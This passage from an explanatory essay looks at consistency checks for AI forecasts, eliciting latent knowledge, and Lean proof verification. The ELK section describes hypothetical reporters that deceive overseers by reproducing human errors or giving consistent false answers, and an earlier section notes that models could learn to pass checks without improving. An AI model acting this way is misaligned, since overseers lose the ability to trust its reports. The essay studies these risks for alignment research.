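|---|---|---|
| $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| $P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B \text{ but not } A)$ | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rephrasing | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| MMLU errors | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Consistency over all ten rules predicted which models forecast well only slightly better than an ordinary knowledge test did. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models tend to be better at both consistency and forecasting, and that they tested a limited selection of models.

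The rules on conditional probability did better, possibly because they are harder to satisfy without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question satisfies seven of the ten rules, including negation and rephrasing, but breaks the three at the top of the table. For example, the rule in the first row would require $0.5 \times 0.5$ to equal 0.5. On the questions from news articles, these three rules had the highest correlations of the ten.

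### Consistency without better forecasts

Paleka and colleagues also tried to make a model more accurate by making it more consistent. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, asks GPT-4o-mini a question and some logically related ones, then replaces the model's answers with the trader's corrected probabilities. It can repeat this several times on the corrected answers.

The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the program applied, but did not reliably improve on the other rules or in accuracy. In the candidate example, changing 50% and 60% to 45% and 55% removes the contradiction without adding any information about the election. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on such checks could likewise learn to pass them without forecasting better. They suggest having an adversary generate new checks that the model is likely to fail.

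Fluri and colleagues had found something similar when they prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those of the rephrasing rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and those of Bayes' rule from 58.8% to 68.6%. A prompt is a rough substitute for training, and the models in both papers are now several generations old. Current models may violate simple rules less often, but fewer violations would not by themselves show that their forecasts are accurate.

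### A model that reports what people would believe

Even a model that satisfied all ten rules could be systematically wrong. The rules follow from probability theory, so any coherent set of beliefs satisfies them, including those of a careful person who has been misled. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) treats this as the central difficulty in getting an AI system to report what it knows.

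They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the *predictor*, predicts what a camera will show after each possible action. Another, the *reporter*, answers questions such as whether the diamond will still be there. Suppose a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and takes the real one. The predictor has to represent the trick to predict the video, but people watching see only a diamond.

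Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training might produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into answers, so it reports that the diamond is gone. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that the diamond is safe. Both give the same answers in situations that people understand correctly, so gold labels can't distinguish them. If some labels are mistaken, training favors the human simulator because it reproduces the mistakes.

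Constraints have an advantage here because they don't directly reward copying human errors. But the human simulator can satisfy them too. A person deceived by the picture would consistently believe that the diamond is there, that nobody took it and that the alarm worked, so none of these errors is visible in the sense used in Liu and Dietterich's theory.

People could check whether a reporter's answers are consistent across situations. Suppose the thief's picture tears in one scenario, exposing the trick, but stays intact in an almost identical one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the first scenario is suspicious. Christiano and colleagues reply that a reporter could learn to anticipate such comparisons and give false answers that are consistent across scenarios. They suspect this is always possible, because otherwise consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth.

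Whether training would find such a strategy depends partly on how much computation it takes. A dishonest reporter may have to consider a huge number of other scenarios before answering, so honesty could be easier. But the difficulty of satisfying human checks depends mainly on how people reason, while translating the predictor's knowledge may get harder as the predictor becomes more complex. If the predictor is complex enough, deception could take less computation than honesty. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check might still favor honesty.

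### Choosing among a few coherent candidates

Collin Burns, one of the developers of contrast-consistent search, has argued that constraints don't have to identify the truth on their own. They only have to reduce the possibilities to a few that people can then tell apart. His argument has four steps:

1. A language model consistently represents only a few features that behave like truth, such as what is true and what people would say is true.
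2. A search for features that satisfy logical rules can find all of them, for instance by repeatedly looking for one that differs from those already found.
3. One of them is what the model itself believes.
4. A further test can identify that one. On questions too hard for any person, the feature for human opinion should be near 50%, while the model's own belief should be confident.

If this is right, very little information is missing. Ten yes-or-no facts, each ruling out half of the remaining candidates, would be enough to identify the right one even among 1,024.

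The experiments on salience cast doubt on the first two steps. Burns expects extra features when a prompt asks about a particular person's views, but probes picked up political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Canavan and colleagues tried something close to his idea by combining several probes, but this helped only in some cases. They also used gold labels to decide whether a high score from an unsupervised probe meant "true" or "false", so their experiments did not show how to get that one yes-or-no fact without labels.

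The fourth step assumes that people are uncertain when they don't know the answer, but they are often confident and wrong. A reporter can also be confident without knowing anything. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains this in response to a different proposal, which would reward reporters for varied answers. Suppose a person watching the vault would give the diamond a 50% chance of being real. The reporter could use an arbitrary detail of the predictor's state to choose between "real" and "fake", then answer every question to match. Its answers would be confident and consistent but wrong half the time, and they would score better on the test for confidence than answers that honestly reported the person's uncertainty.

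In Burns's defense, training a model only to predict text does little to encourage such a strategy, and his method looks for features the model already has. The disagreement is partly about what a solution has to achieve. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however training shapes the model, whereas Burns wants one that works on the networks people build. For those networks, it matters most whether the truth is easier to read from the activations than human opinion is.

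Existing experiments hardly settle this. Internal coherence maximization guessed authors' gender well, a task people do badly, but nothing suggests that the model prominently represented people's wrong guesses. TruthfulQA does include questions on which popular belief is wrong, but in the experiment that used it, the logical rule leaked gold labels.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a much stronger check. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer verifies that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. A proof that passes establishes the theorem as stated, no matter who wrote it or how, unless the checker has a bug or the proof adds an unsound axiom.

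Checking proofs in Lean makes it safe to accept them from an unreliable model. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems and proves 100 theorems correctly. Lean rejects the other 900 attempts. A consistency rule that a third of the wrong answers satisfied would instead accept 300 wrong answers along with the 100 right ones.

OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 shows that such checking is useful but can leave many results unchecked. The company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean proof might contain errors. A day later, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*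 (2026) reports. At that point only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, so readers had to rely on other forms of review for the rest.

A Lean proof also doesn't show that the theorem means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes but accidentally states the theorem for numbers that are both even and odd. No such number exists, so the theorem is vacuously true and Lean accepts a very short proof. The digit classifier that never output a 9 satisfied its if-then rule in the same way.

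The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, are a real case where the wording matters. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can develop a singularity in finite time. The official problem includes several statements, and OpenAI claims to have proved the ones labeled C and D, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify the argument. Anyone can now rerun the check, but a person still has to compare the Lean theorem, including the definitions it depends on, with the official statements.

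That comparison can be much easier than following the proof, which is why proof checking is promising for overseeing models that are better at mathematics than people. Proof checking works only where people can state precisely what they want to know. A program can prove that a lock's software never opens the door without the right code, given a formal description of the software. To prove that the diamond is still in the vault, it would need premises about the thief, the camera and the building, and Lean can't check whether those premises are true.
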